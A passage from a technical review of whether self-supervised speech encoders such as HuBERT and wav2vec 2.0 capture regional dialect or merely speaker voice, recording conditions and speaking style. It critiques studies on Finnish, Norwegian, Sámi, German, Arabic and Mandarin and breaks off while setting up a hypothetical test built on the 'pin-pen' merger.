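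Other cues are harder to classify as shortcuts. Most North Sámi speakers also speak the majority language of their country. When Kakouros and Hiovain-Asikainen ran a language identifier on the Sámi recordings, it labelled 29% of those from Finland as Finnish and 20% of those from Norway as Norwegian. Traces of Finnish are a real feature of their speech, but they follow the national border, which does not match the traditional dialect boundaries.

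Researchers test whether a classifier is recognising voices rather than dialects by changing how they split the data. A speaker-dependent split puts some of each person's speech in training and some in testing, while a speaker-independent split keeps each person's speech in only one of the two. *Finnish Dialect Identification* states that its test speakers were absent from training, but the random split by utterance that Kuparinen criticised would have put nearly every speaker in both parts.

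Classifiers that try to detect depression from speech can have the same problem. *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?* (2026) examines such classifiers built on the vectors of frozen encoders, including wav2vec 2.0. Most of them scored very high when the same people appeared in training and testing, but a linear classifier on wav2vec 2.0 was right only 54% of the time on new people. Only models that were also good at telling the speakers apart had the exceptionally high scores.

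### Familiar and new speakers

Kuparinen compared the two kinds of split on 65 hours of Finnish and 173 hours of Norwegian from 465 speakers. The Finnish encoder was a wav2vec 2.0 model trained on 150,000 hours of Finnish speech, and the Norwegian one was MMS, a multilingual encoder based on wav2vec 2.0 and trained on more than 1,000 languages. Neither was HuBERT. Both stayed frozen, and a linear classifier took as input the mean and standard deviation over time of each utterance's sixth-layer vectors.

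The scores below are macro F1 scores. For each dialect,

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

where precision is the share of utterances labelled with the dialect that really belong to it, and recall is the share of the dialect's utterances that the classifier finds. Macro F1 averages this over the dialects, so a small dialect counts as much as a large one. Guessing would be right about 12% of the time in both languages.

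| Training data | Finnish, 8 dialects | Norwegian, 9 dialects |
|---|---|---|
| **Test speakers also in training** | | |
| Manual transcripts | 74.9 | 53.0 |
| Original recordings | 88.8 | 91.7 |
| Recordings converted to one voice per dialect | 16.1 | 12.6 |
| **Test speakers not in training** | | |
| Manual transcripts | 61.9 | 47.2 |
| Original recordings | 24.3 | 50.5 |
| Original plus pitch-shifted, noisy copies | 27.6 | 51.7 |
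| Original plus copies in one converted voice | 21.1 | 51.3 |
| Original plus copies in four converted voices | 29.6 | 49.3 |

With the original recordings, the Finnish score fell by 64 points when the test speakers were new, and the Norwegian score fell by 41. Both splits used the same encoder and kind of classifier, so the high scores on familiar speakers depended largely on the classifier having trained on those speakers. Using MMS for Finnish as well gave 27.1 on new speakers, so the low score was not specific to one encoder.

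Voices can't explain the whole drop, though. Transcripts contain no timbre or pitch, yet the transcript classifiers also scored lower on new speakers, by 13 points in Finnish and 6 in Norwegian. A person's favourite words, the topics of an interview and the speech of a particular village all help to identify familiar speakers. The village's speech is real dialect information, so a speaker-independent split is also a harder test of dialect, because the classifier has to recognise a region from places that may not be in its training data.

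The result also depends on which speakers are in the test set. Kuparinen used a single speaker-independent split and names this as a limitation. In Finnish, about ten interviews covered eight dialects, so most dialects had one test speaker. The 95% confidence interval for the score of 24.3 is narrow, from 23.1 to 25.5, but the same set-up scored 32.4 on the ten or so other speakers used for tuning. Part of that gap may arise because the settings were chosen to suit the tuning speakers. In *Improving Low-Resource Dialect Classification Using Retrieval-based Voice Conversion*, Fischbach, Karimi and colleagues (2025) repeated their German experiments on 250 random speaker-independent splits, and their scores typically varied by four or five points even with up to 69 test speakers. A different Finnish split could easily move the score by that much or more, but not by 64 points.

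For HuBERT itself, the closest comparison is the North Sámi study. Kakouros and Hiovain-Asikainen trained a small neural network on vectors from the last layer of each frozen encoder and averaged the results over three splits of each type. In the speaker-independent splits, they held out three people from each of the four dialects. Random guessing would give 25% accuracy.

| Representation | Accuracy, familiar speakers | Accuracy, new speakers |
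|---|---|---|
| XLS-R | 90.1% | 62.9% |
| HuBERT | 82.2% | 47.9% |
| WavLM | 70.6% | 44.0% |
| MFCCs | 83.7% | 37.0% |

MFCCs did slightly better than HuBERT on familiar speakers, so a classifier can exploit its familiarity with a speaker using only a summary of the spectrum. HuBERT did better only on new speakers, by 11 points. This suggests that HuBERT represents something about the dialects that MFCCs miss. However, the new speakers came from the same four collections, so the uneven mix of read and spontaneous speech could account for some of that advantage. Kakouros and Hiovain-Asikainen also suspect that their classifiers picked up differences in recording conditions.

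Bystrich, Hamm and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Identify Spoken Dialects like a Linguist?*, gave HuBERT a harder test by changing both the speakers and the collection. They took a version of HuBERT trained on 147 languages, fine-tuned it on Swiss German speech from 316 people, and tested it on another collection with one speaker per dialect. With eight dialects, it got 26% of the clips right, about twice the rate expected from guessing. When choosing between two broad regions, it got 66%, against 72.5% for a linguist who worked from automatic phonetic transcripts. The two-region test had only 80 clips from four people, so the linguist's lead amounts to five clips. The team also chose HuBERT's training settings by their results on the test collection, which probably inflated its scores.

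Bystrich and colleagues write that encoders like HuBERT capture "primarily acoustic similarity rather than linguistic knowledge", but their experiment doesn't test this. When a classifier trained on one collection scores poorly on another, it could mean that HuBERT lacks dialect information, or that the classifier relied on cues specific to the first collection.

### What one voice per dialect shows

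To demonstrate the shortcut, Kuparinen used voice conversion to create training data in which each dialect had a single voice of its own. Voice conversion software makes a recording sound as though someone else had spoken it, while keeping the words and, ideally, the pronunciation. The test utterances kept their original voices. The scores fell sharply to 16.1 and 12.6, and Kuparinen concludes that the classifier had learned to connect voices with dialects and could not handle voices it had never encountered.

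The condition makes voice a perfect predictor of dialect by design, so it shows that the classifier uses voice as a shortcut when voice predicts dialect. It does not measure how much the classifier relied on voices in the original recordings, where each dialect has several speakers. The collapse may also have occurred because the conversion damaged the dialect features, or because a classifier trained only on artificial speech fails on natural speech.

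Kuparinen's own data count against the first reason. A separate experiment trained speech recognisers, built from the same encoders, to transcribe the dialects phonetically. The Finnish recogniser got 9.7% of characters wrong when trained on the original recordings and 16.8% when trained on one voice per dialect. A text classifier given the second version's transcripts scored 45.8, compared with 16.1 for the audio classifier after the same voice conversion. A good deal of dialect information therefore survived the conversion, but the audio classifier did not use it.

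Abdullah and colleagues tested the second reason in Arabic. They fine-tuned MMS to distinguish four regional dialects and Modern Standard Arabic, using only converted speech. One model trained on the same 12 voices for all five varieties, and the other on a different 12 for each. They then tested both models on natural recordings.

| Training data for MMS | Accuracy, same TV source | Accuracy, other sources |
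|---|---|---|
| Original recordings | 75.9% | 59.6% |
| Converted, 12 voices shared by all varieties | 83.4% | 76.6% |
| Converted, 12 separate voices per variety | 27.3% | 24.3% |

Training only on artificial speech did not itself lower accuracy, since the model with shared voices did better than the one trained on natural speech. Accuracy fell close to the 20% expected from guessing only when voice was linked to variety. Twelve voices per variety were not enough to prevent this, which is worrying because the Finnish interviews have about the same number per dialect. However, converted voices probably vary less than real ones, and Abdullah and colleagues fine-tuned the whole encoder, whereas Kuparinen trained only a classifier on top of it.

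### What the classifier leaves unused

The transcripts also help to separate what an encoder represents from what a classifier uses. For new Finnish speakers, a text classifier scored 48.1 on the recogniser's transcripts, about twice the audio classifier's 24.3. The recogniser's training started from the weights of the frozen encoder used by the audio classifier, so those weights were evidently a good starting point for recognising dialect features. Transcripts also prevent a classifier from relying on the speaker's voice, because they record pronunciation but not timbre.

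The comparison shows that the audio classifier's score of 24.3 is a poor estimate of how much dialect information the recordings and the encoder can yield. It doesn't prove that the dialect features were easy to read from the encoder's original vectors, because the recogniser had also learned from phonetic transcripts of other people's speech. The text classifier also had the advantage of learning from manual transcripts that note dialect pronunciations letter by letter.

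In Norwegian, by contrast, the audio classifier scored 50.5 on new speakers, slightly above the 47.2 from manual transcripts. Kuparinen suggests that the Norwegian dialects may differ more clearly in sound, and that the transcripts are less consistent. The larger number of speakers may also have helped, because it is harder to memorise several hundred voices than 80. A classifier on a frozen encoder can therefore recognise regional speech in new speakers, even if it would also use speakers' voices when the same people appear in training and test data.

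Transcribing speech depends less on familiarity with the speaker than classifying its dialect does. The Norwegian recogniser got 19.3% of characters wrong with familiar speakers and 20.2% with new ones. Transcribing a word requires distinguishing its sounds, and the speaker's identity helps little with that.

### Read and spontaneous speech

A speaker-independent split rules out recognising individuals, but not the style of speech or the recording equipment. Perez-Toro, Arias-Vergara and colleagues (2026), in *Do Speech Representations Preserve Regional Accent Across Read and Spontaneous Speech?*, examined both in recordings of 500 German speakers from nine regions. They compared ten kinds of representation, averaging each speaker's vectors into one, and used five splits in which no speaker appeared in both training and testing. Their score is the unweighted average recall,

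UAR = average over regions of (speakers correctly identified / speakers in the region)

so guessing gives 1/9, or 0.11. On read speech, the large version of HuBERT scored 0.385, close to WavLM at 0.397 and XLSR, a multilingual wav2vec 2.0 model, at 0.391. Whisper, a speech recogniser trained on transcribed speech, did best with 0.489. Two speaker embeddings, which come from networks trained to tell voices apart, scored 0.270 and 0.243. When the task was only to separate Low German from High German regions, HuBERT reached 0.762, where guessing gives 0.5.

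The classifiers built on the best representations did much worse when the style of speech changed. The one for Whisper scored 0.11 when trained on read speech and tested on spontaneous speech, no better than guessing, and 0.18 when the styles were swapped. XLSR scored 0.14 and 0.19, and Perez-Toro and colleagues describe a similar decline for the self-supervised encoders as a group. The score for one of the speaker embeddings hardly changed, going from 0.25 to 0.23. Locating a speaker's home town gave the same pattern. Whisper's typical error rose from 148 to 363 kilometres, which is worse than the 242 kilometres from always choosing the average location.

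A classifier can score at chance even when the vectors still contain the regional information. Suppose one number in a vector is 1 for northern speakers and −1 for southern ones when they read aloud, and speaking freely adds 3 to everybody's number. A classifier trained on read speech would draw the line at 0. It would put all the spontaneous recordings, at 4 and 2, in the north and score 0.5, the same as guessing. A classifier trained on spontaneous speech would draw the line at 3 and make no mistakes. Whisper's vectors are consistent with this example, because a classifier trained and tested on spontaneous speech scored 0.431. The vectors contained information about region in both styles, but the classifier's rule for using it did not carry over.

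Such large shifts are plausible. *What do self-supervised speech representations encode?* (Linke, Kádár and colleagues, 2023) found that the sound codes XLSR assigns to Austrian speakers differ more between reading and conversation than they do from the codes for German speakers in conversation.

Some of the decline may also reflect real differences in pronunciation rather than the classifier's reliance on style. The read material included digits, commands and prepared sentences, while for the spontaneous recordings the speakers imagined addressing someone from their home region. Many people would use more dialect when speaking to someone from home than when reading aloud, so a classifier trained on their read speech would be tested on features that were rare in its training data.

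Perez-Toro and colleagues also checked other possible shortcuts, mostly with Whisper.

| Possible shortcut | Check | Nine-region score |
|---|---|---|
| Age and sex | Classify from these two facts alone | 0.141 |
| Prompts | Use different sentences in training and testing | About 0.48 falls to 0.40 |
| Amount of speech | Match the length of the recordings | 0.486 becomes 0.488 |
| Microphone | Train on one microphone, test on another | 0.36 falls to 0.27 |

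Age, sex and duration explained almost none of the result. Changing the microphone had a larger effect, lowering the score by a quarter, but most of the regional signal remained. The number of speakers also mattered. The Whisper classifier identified 65% of the Bavarian speakers (there were 100) but only 10% of the South Franconian speakers (there were 13).

To investigate why the speaker embedding held up so well, the team measured how often the read-speech vector closest to a person's spontaneous-speech vector came from the same person. The rate was about 99% for the speaker embeddings and at most 10% for the encoders that mainly represent content. Across the ten representations, those that matched people better also transferred better, with a rank correlation of 0.74. The team calls this result exploratory because the correlation weakens and is no longer significant without the two speaker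 embeddings, and is also not significant after correction for multiple tests.

Speaker embeddings scored about 0.25 in both styles, only twice as good as guessing, so the result doesn't show that they represent dialects better. An embedding that stays constant across a person's speaking styles may also encode other things that stay the same, such as the microphone if both recordings come from the same session. The result still complicates the usual contrast between voice and dialect, because regional accent is part of what makes a person's voice recognisable.

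### Do the remedies work?

If dialect classifiers are recognising voices, changing the voices in the training data should help. In their main experiment, Abdullah and colleagues added voice-converted copies to the natural recordings. They fine-tuned MMS on 54 hours of television speech and tested it on more television speech and on 12 hours from radio, TEDx talks, television dramas and theatre.

| Training data | Size of training set | Accuracy, television | Accuracy, four new sources |
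|---|---|---|---|
| Original recordings | 1× | 75.9% | 60.2% |
| Plus noise, pitch shifts and other standard changes | 5× | 81.6% | 70.8% |
| Plus copies in one converted voice | 2× | 82.2% | 72.7% |
| Plus copies in four converted voices | 5× | 85.3% | 80.7% |

The second and last rows have training sets of the same size, so the 10-point difference on new sources comes from the type of copy, not the amount of data. *Saarland-Groningen at NADI 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports a similar gain in Arabic, from 68.7% to 76.4%, after adding voice conversion when fine-tuning w2v-BERT 2.0.

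Kuparinen used the same approach but got a different result. Adding four converted voices gave the best audio score for new speakers in Finnish but the worst in Norwegian. On the speakers reserved for tuning, the four-voice version was the best in both languages, and a single converted voice, which had lowered the Finnish score for new speakers, raised it slightly. These changes reversed from one small group of speakers to the next, so they are mostly noise. Fischbach and colleagues used 250 splits, so they could detect small effects. For 20 German dialect groups, converted copies raised the weighted F1 score by about three points within each of three age groups, but only from 40.4 to 41.2 when they combined the groups.

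One possible explanation is that the Arabic systems fine-tuned the encoder, while the Nordic and German experiments kept it frozen and trained only a classifier on its vectors. Fine-tuning on the same sentence in several voices can make the encoder represent voices less strongly, while a frozen encoder's vectors still carry a lot of voice information. But the studies also differ in other ways. Kuparinen points to the larger number of dialects and the older recordings, and the Arabic varieties are easy for experienced native listeners to tell apart. A direct test would compare frozen and fine-tuned versions of one encoder on the same dialects. None of these experiments used HuBERT.

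Voice conversion can also alter the evidence that a dialect classifier needs. In the German recordings, it left the average pitch almost unchanged but raised the average first formant from 536 to 624 hertz. Many dialects differ in their vowels, so making speakers' formants more alike could blur some regional differences along with personal ones.

Recent systems still perform poorly on new sources of speech, a weakness that *On the Robustness of Arabic Speech Dialect Identification* (2023) identified. *NADI 2026* (Sullivan, Talafha and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which teams had to identify Arabic dialects in newly collected recordings without knowing which countries these came from. The organisers' baseline, a network originally designed to recognise speakers, fell from 81.2% accuracy on familiar kinds of recording to 28.7% on the new ones. The best team reached 56.2% with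 a system that relied mainly on an Arabic encoder trained with random-projection labels (the BEST-RQ method) and gave a 30% weight to text. Three of the top five systems combined text with audio, which fits Kuparinen's finding that transcripts help with unfamiliar Finnish speakers.

Another approach is to remove the unwanted information from the vectors. *Mitigating Accent-Language Confusion in Self-Supervised Speech Representations for Language Identification* (2026) does this for MMS models that often mistake accented English for the speaker's first language. It fits a linear boundary between native English and native speech in those first languages, then removes the direction across that boundary from the vectors. This corrected many of the errors without affecting native speech, while removing a random direction gave no such improvement.

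For dialect classification, one would have to remove the speaker's voice and keep the accent. Kuparinen proposes finding and suppressing the dimensions that hold most of the speaker information. This may be difficult in HuBERT, because Naowarat and colleagues had trouble isolating speaker information for new speakers, and a dialect classifier needs to work on new speakers.

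## Do the encoders place dialects by linguistic relationship or by overall sound?

A dialect classifier uses whatever separates its training labels, including the voices of a few speakers. Researchers can avoid this by measuring how far apart speakers lie in the encoder's own vectors and comparing those distances with a dialect map or listeners' judgements. Without a classifier, there is no risk of memorising which speakers belong to which region, but the distances reflect voice, microphone and speaking style as well as accent.

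### From two recordings to one distance

The usual method needs recordings of two people saying the same words. The software aligns the encoder's frame vectors for the two recordings by dynamic time warping, as in ABX tests. If d(i, j) is the distance between frame i of one recording and frame j of the other, the lowest cost of aligning everything up to those frames is

D(i, j) = d(i, j) + min( D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1), D(i−1, j−1) )

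The value at the last frame of both recordings is the total for that word or sentence. The software divides this total by the length of the recordings, so that long words don't dominate, and averages the results over all the words the two people have in common.

Suppose each frame were a single number. Anna says a word as 1, 5, 5, 2, and Ben, who speaks faster, says it as 1, 5, 2. Both of Anna's 5s align with Ben's single 5, so the distance is 0. Carla uses a different vowel and says 1, 3, 2. Anna's two 5s each differ from Carla's 3 by 2, for a total of 4, and dividing by the seven frames in the two recordings gives 0.57. Ben's speed doesn't affect the distance, but Carla's vowel does. The distance would be the same if the 3 came from Carla's higher voice or a different microphone.

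### Do the distances agree with listeners?

Bartelds, de Vries and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Representations for Modeling Variation in Speech*, tried this on 280 non-native speakers of English reading the same 69-word paragraph. They computed each person's average distance from 115 native speakers of American English and compared it with accent ratings from 1,143 American listeners. They did the same for 62 Dutch speakers of English. They also compared the distances between 15 Norwegians, one from each of 15 dialect areas, with listeners' ratings of how different the dialects sounded. The table shows how strongly the distances correlated with the ratings.

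| Basis of the distance | English, many native languages | English, Dutch speakers | Norwegian dialects |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0, audio only | 0.85 | 0.70 | not reported |
| wav2vec 2.0, also trained on English transcripts | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Phonetic transcriptions made by hand | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| MFCCs | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.22 |

On foreign accents, the encoder was at least as good as the transcriptions and far better than MFCCs. On Norwegian, the only real dialect test of the three, the transcriptions were clearly better. Bartelds and colleagues point to the lack of a Norwegian encoder as an explanation. Having only one speaker per dialect may matter as much, because the recordings mixed differences between dialects with differences between speakers' voices, which transcriptions leave out.

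The distances do not simply reflect overall sound, though. Bartelds and colleagues compared recordings of the word "living" on a scale from 0 to 1. With the encoder trained on transcripts, two ordinary repetitions were 0.18 apart. Changing the recording device raised the distance only to 0.29, while a rising intonation raised it to 0.61 and a lengthened first syllable to 0.91. With MFCCs, changing the device gave 0.88, about the same as changing the intonation. Training on transcripts may explain some of the encoder's robustness to the recording device. Herron, Rossato and colleagues (2025) found in *Speaker Group Encoding in Self-supervised Speech Recognition Models* that such training makes a speaker's age and gender much harder to detect in the later layers, while dialect stays about as detectable.

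A follow-up on Dutch reversed the Norwegian result. Bartelds and Wieling (2022), in *Quantifying Language Variation Acoustically with Few Resources*, used ten words from each of 106 places in the Netherlands, about six seconds of speech per place. They sorted the places into four clusters and compared these with the areas where people speak Frisian, Low Saxon, Limburgish and Dutch. The mismatch score was 0.46 for transcriptions, 0.34 for encoders trained on English or Dutch, and 0.20 for a multilingual encoder. All three encoders had also been trained on transcripts. The comparison somewhat favours the encoders, because Bartelds and Wieling picked the best of 24 layers using the same data, and the transcription method has no layers. *Dialetto, ma Quanto Dialetto?* (2024) has since applied the method to Italian dialects, with 20 recorded words per site.

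The closest test of HuBERT itself uses American English. In *Quantifying perceptual similarity of connected speech*, Kim, Zeng and colleagues used recordings of 20 white men reading two sentences, five men each from New England, the North, the North Midland and the South, and computed the HuBERT distance between each pair of talkers. In an earlier experiment, native and second-language listeners had sorted the same recordings into groups of similar talkers, so the number of listeners who put two talkers together measures how alike they sounded. The table gives average similarity in standard deviations above or below the mean.

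| Sentence | Source of the judgement | Same dialect | Different dialects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | HuBERT | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| 1 | Native listeners | 1.3 | −0.4 |
| 1 | Second-language listeners | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| 2 | HuBERT | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| 2 | Second-language listeners | 0.3 | −0.1 |

HuBERT did group talkers by region, and like the listeners it had trouble separating North from North Midland. But its gap between same-dialect and different-dialect talkers was about half that of native listeners. Kim and colleagues suggest that HuBERT and second-language listeners both rely on acoustic cues and lack the social knowledge that native listeners attach to each dialect. This would fit Millet and Dunbar's finding that HuBERT's distances are not tuned to a native language. However, HuBERT closely resembles second-language listeners only on the first sentence, and five talkers per region are too few to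 conclude much from the difference between sentences. Native listeners might also look more categorical partly because the sorting task made them draw boundaries, which measuring distances does not require.

Averaging over talkers can reduce the noise that individual voices add to dialect comparisons. In any one direction, the average of 25 voices varies a fifth as much as single voices do. *A Theoretical Framework for Acoustic Neighbor Embeddings* (2024) applies this to a different kind of audio embedding, one that isn't a self-supervised encoder. For each word of Kim and colleagues' first sentence, it averages the speakers of each dialect and compares the averages. The resulting family tree of six American dialects was identical to one from a listening experiment. So HuBERT's modest match with listeners on single talkers doesn't mean that its dialect information is weak, because differences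 between people may hide some of it.

### Maps without matching sentences

Large collections of spontaneous speech offer many more speakers, but the speakers say different things, so there are no matching words to align. Törö, Suni and Šimko (2024), in *Emergent Dialectal Patterns*, instead represented each of 5,457 Finns from 17 regions by an average vector from a version of XLS-R trained to identify languages. For each pair of regions, they trained classifiers to tell the two apart and used the accuracy on new speakers as the distance. An accuracy of 50% means the classifiers can't tell the regions apart.

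Clustering the regions by these distances split Finland into northeastern and southwestern halves, roughly along the traditional boundary between eastern and western dialects. The finer clusters also made geographical sense, though they divided the traditional Savo dialect area among four groups. The overall map is more convincing than any single distance, because each accuracy came from only 66 test speakers and so has a standard error of about six percentage points at 60%.

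The agreement with the traditional map does not show what the classifiers relied on. The vectors explained 73 to 90% of the variance in speaking rate, average pitch and similar measures, but the classifiers' last hidden layer explained only 11 to 29%. Törö and colleagues conclude that the classifiers did not depend overwhelmingly on such properties. They balanced the regions by gender but not by age, income or education, and they note that people in richer areas may own better recording equipment. Neighbouring regions tend to be alike in these ways too, so these differences could also produce a map that looks geographically sensible.

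In a smaller study, *From 'Snippet-lects' to Doculects and Dialects*, Guillaume, Wisniewski and Michaud (2023) trained simple classifiers on XLSR vectors from 12 little-documented language varieties, then tested them on five-second clips of a thirteenth that was not in the training data. The classifiers labelled 72% of clips of Yongning Na, spoken in southwestern China, as Lataddi Na, the dialect of a nearby village. They labelled 84% of clips of the Croatian variety spoken in the Italian village of Montemitro as a sister variety. But they labelled 99% of clips of Nongtrei, a dialect of Lyngam, as a dialect of another language, War, and none as the other Lyngam dialect.

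Most of these dialects had a single speaker, and the same linguist had often recorded the dialects of one language with the same microphone, so sister dialects could match because of the equipment. Guillaume and colleagues checked by training a classifier to predict the file name, a proxy for the speaker and recording conditions. It scored 0.45, against 0.95 for predicting the dialect, and they conclude that the dialect classifier relied largely on linguistic information. This control is weaker than it appears, because a classifier could recognise the microphone used for every file of a dialect without being able to tell those files apart. A low score on file names is therefore compatible with a heavy reliance on equipment. Another control gives a better idea of the size of the problem: when the researchers sorted the varieties into five arbitrary groups, a classifier still scored 0.85, compared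 with 0.92 for the real languages.

### When style outweighs region

The clearest evidence for overall sound comes from recordings of the same people in conversation and reading aloud. Linke and colleagues counted how often XLSR used each of its sound codes for each speaker, compared these profiles, and placed the speakers in a three-dimensional space. The 38 Austrians' conversations lay 2.3 units from their own read speech but only 0.46 from the closest set of conversations recorded in Germany. Hungarian speech was more than 7 units from the Austrian conversations, so language mattered most, then style, then region.

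Speakers using the same style did separate by region, at least when reading. When Linke and colleagues sorted the speakers into six clusters, 95% of the Austrian readers fell into one cluster and 71% of the German readers into another, while the most casual Austrian and German conversations shared a cluster. The two groups of readers read different texts in different recording projects, which could explain some of the separation.

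XLSR's sound codes come from below the transformer, and counting them ignores the order of the sounds. People also use different words in conversation than when reading a story. The result therefore shows how a crude acoustic profile arranges speakers and is weaker evidence about the upper layers. But the drop in accuracy that Perez-Toro and colleagues found between read and spontaneous German involves those layers, and it suggests that style strongly influences them too.

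### The Pacific cluster

When the clusters are of whole languages instead of dialects, researchers can check them against known family trees. Kim, Kim and Mortensen (2026), in *Scaling Self-Supervised Speech Models Uncovers Deep Linguistic Relationships*, compared four versions of MMS that were trained to identify different numbers of languages, from 126 to 4,017. For each of 49 languages, they averaged the final layer's vectors over all the recordings, then clustered the averages. They measured how well the clusters matched known subfamilies with an index that is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for random groups. The index stayed near 0.47 for the three versions trained on fewer languages and rose to 0.74 for the 4,017-language version.

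Some of the largest version's clusters combined languages from different families. Mandarin, Cantonese, Korean and Japanese formed one, and Iranian and Turkic languages formed another, which is consistent with long histories of contact within each group. Another cluster joined Papuan languages, Australian languages and the Oceanic branch of Austronesian, which have no established common ancestor. The researchers attribute this cluster to contact over thousands of years and trace it to acoustic features. The recordings of these Pacific languages had a wider loudness range and less spectral variation than the others. Seven of the 25 dimensions that most reliably separated the Pacific languages correlated with loudness range.

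That correlation is weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers selected those dimensions for differing between the Pacific languages and the rest, and loudness range also differs between these groups. Two quantities that are both higher in one group will correlate across all 49 languages even if they are otherwise unrelated. A correlation within each group would be more informative. The contrast with the smaller model, trained on 1,024 languages, also depends on using the strictest significance threshold. At a looser threshold, loudness range correlated with 18.3% of the selected dimensions in the smaller model and 18.9% in the larger.

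The recordings could also explain the Pacific cluster. Its languages come from DoReCo, a collection of fieldwork recordings, while 35 of the 49 languages come from FLEURS, in which people read sentences aloud. A story told in a village could easily differ in loudness range from a sentence read into a phone. The researchers point out that other DoReCo languages, such as Jahai and Northern Alta, joined their own families instead of the Pacific cluster, which counts against the recordings being the only cause. But Māori, the one Oceanic language from FLEURS, clustered with English. The researchers attribute this to colonial contact and to Māori's position outside Melanesia. Both explanations are reasonable, but the difference in recordings is also a reasonable one.

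The cluster is also hard to attribute to the number of languages. Only four of the 49 languages were new to the largest model's training, and all four (Teop, Vera'a, Savosavo and Warlpiri) belong to the Pacific cluster. The extra training therefore taught the model to identify some of the languages whose grouping became clearer.

The cluster had 57% support, meaning it appeared in 57% of 1,000 trees built from resampled recordings. Resampling tests whether the cluster depends on particular clips, but it can't detect a property shared by every recording of a language. Even full support would not show shared ancestry, which linguists establish from regular correspondences between the sounds of related words, such as the "f" in English "father" and "foot" and the "p" in Latin *pater* and *pes*. An average over whole recordings discards the words, so it can only show that languages sound alike,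 whether through inheritance, contact or chance.

### Why Beijing speech looks different

The distance between two dialects doesn't show which sounds are responsible for it. Shang, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Probing in the Wild*, examined this for eight regional varieties of Mandarin, using a wav2vec 2.0 model trained on Mandarin videos and podcasts. They had no phonetic transcriptions, so they used a universal phone recogniser to label about 80,000 frames and the PanPhon database to convert each phone into articulatory features. They then trained linear probes to predict each feature from the model's seventh layer, and no speaker appeared in both the training and test data. The table gives macro F1 scores for some of the features.

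| Feature | Beijing | Average of the other seven | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strident (hissing sounds such as [s]) | 0.664 | 0.659 | 0.005 |
| Labial (made with the lips) | 0.653 | 0.641 | 0.012 |
| Back (tongue drawn back, as in [u]) | 0.783 | 0.593 | 0.190 |
| Nasal | 0.782 | 0.582 | 0.200 |
| Coronal (made with the front of the tongue) | 0.798 | 0.595 | 0.203 |
| Syllabic (mostly vowels) | 0.825 | 0.616 | 0.209 |
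| Velaric (clicks) | 0.833 | 0.541 | 0.292 |

Shang and colleagues conclude that the encoder represents obvious features equally well in every dialect, while how well it represents subtler ones depends on how close the dialect is to the training data. This is plausible, since Beijing speech is the closest to standard Mandarin, but two rows of the table don't fit. The gap for syllabic sounds is as large as for nasals, even though syllabic sounds are mostly vowels and telling vowels from consonants is among the easiest tasks in speech processing. The largest gap is for clicks, which Mandarin doesn't have. Shang and colleagues leave clicks out of their analysis for that reason, but the score suggests that something other than the encoder is producing at least part of the pattern.

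Errors in the automatic labels are one possible explanation for the gaps in the table. Shang and colleagues argue that such errors would lower the scores for all features about equally, but a recogniser that performs poorly on an unfamiliar dialect will probably confuse some sounds much more than others. Macro F1 would magnify the effect because it counts every class equally. Suppose a probe scores 0.8 on each of two common classes and 0.2 on a third that exists only because of a few mislabelled frames. Its macro F1 is 0.6, while in a dialect without those frames it is 0.8, a gap like the ones in the table. Scores for each class would show whether this happened. The labels do carry some real information, since the probe for constricted glottis did best on Jiang-Huai Mandarin, which preserves an old tone ending in a glottal stop, the catch in the throat in "uh-oh".

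### Shifted or scattered

Phones can be harder to recognise in one group's speech for two reasons. The group's [i], for example, may be in a different part of the embedding space from everyone else's, or in the same part but more spread out. Training a probe on the group's own speech would fix the first problem but not the second. Herron, Rossato and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and typifying demographic unfairness in phoneme-level embeddings*, used this distinction to compare speaker groups in recordings of 951 Americans giving voice commands. They tested WavLM, wav2vec 2.0 and other encoders, mostly after training on transcripts, and got similar results without that training.

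They also measured the scatter directly. For each speaker and phoneme, they took 30 examples and computed the average squared distance from each example to its three nearest neighbours.

Scatter explained more than shifted phonemes did. Children's phonemes were more spread out than adults', and African American speakers' more than white speakers'. In the final layers, Latino and Asian speakers' phonemes were also more spread out than those of native speakers of American English. The groups with more scatter also had lower phoneme scores, and in the later layers the ranking stayed the same whichever group the probe had trained on. Training a probe only on children did not help even with children. There was some evidence of shifted phonemes for the dialect groups, because probes trained on a group's own speech did slightly better on that speech, mostly in the early layers. The same was true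 of men and women, although they did not differ significantly in scatter or overall scores.

Herron and colleagues merged the six American regional dialects into one group, so the "dialect" groups in this study were native, Latino and Asian speakers. The result therefore mainly concerns foreign accents. If it extends to regional dialects, a greater distance between two speakers might partly reflect one speaker's scattered representations rather than a consistent difference in pronunciation.

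The recordings were clean and of similar quality for all speakers, so equipment is an unlikely cause. Label errors are harder to rule out. Software marked where each phoneme begins and ends, and if it does this less accurately for children, their examples will contain more of the neighbouring sounds and look more scattered, however well the encoder represents them. Herron and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the scatter comes from this.

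The other obvious cause is too little similar speech in the training data. In the wav2vec 2.0 model trained only on English audiobooks, the best and worst dialect groups were 7.7% apart on phoneme recognition. In the multilingual XLS-R the gap was 6.2%, so broader training data left most of it in place. Herron and colleagues also cite their own earlier finding that encoders pretrained only on non-English speech have the same biases as English ones. An encoder that has never processed English can't have learned to favour native speakers from its training data, so some groups' speech may be harder to represent. Nobody has yet run the equivalent test on Mandarin by repeating the probes with an encoder trained on another language. If Beijing speech still came out ahead, neither the Mandarin training data nor any knowledge of Mandarin phonology could explain it.

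## How can a test separate linguistic knowledge from acoustic similarity?

An encoder whose distances match a dialect map may have learned the dialects, or it may respond to something else that makes neighbours sound alike. To tell which, a test needs people who share a dialect feature but sound different, and people who sound alike but don't share the feature. The merger of "pin" and "pen" in Southern American English provides both. The experiment below, which uses this merger, is hypothetical, and its numbers are invented.

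Many Southerners pronounce "pin" and "pen" the same way. For these speakers, the vowels [ɪ], as in "pit", and [ɛ], as in "pet", merge only before nasal consonants such as "n" and "m". So "him" and "hem" also sound the same, while "pit" and "pet" stay distinct. *Production and perception of the Pin-Pen merger* (2021), a survey of 277 speakers across the US, found that merged speakers were as likely to pronounce both words with [ɛ] as with [ɪ], with no apparent social or geographic pattern. Two people with the merger may therefore say "pen" differently, and one of them may say it just like someone without the merger.

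### Crossing sound with category

A test can use pairs of speakers who each say "pen", and vary how alike the two recordings sound independently of whether the speakers have the same vowel system.

| | The two recordings sound alike | The two recordings sound different |
|---|---|---|
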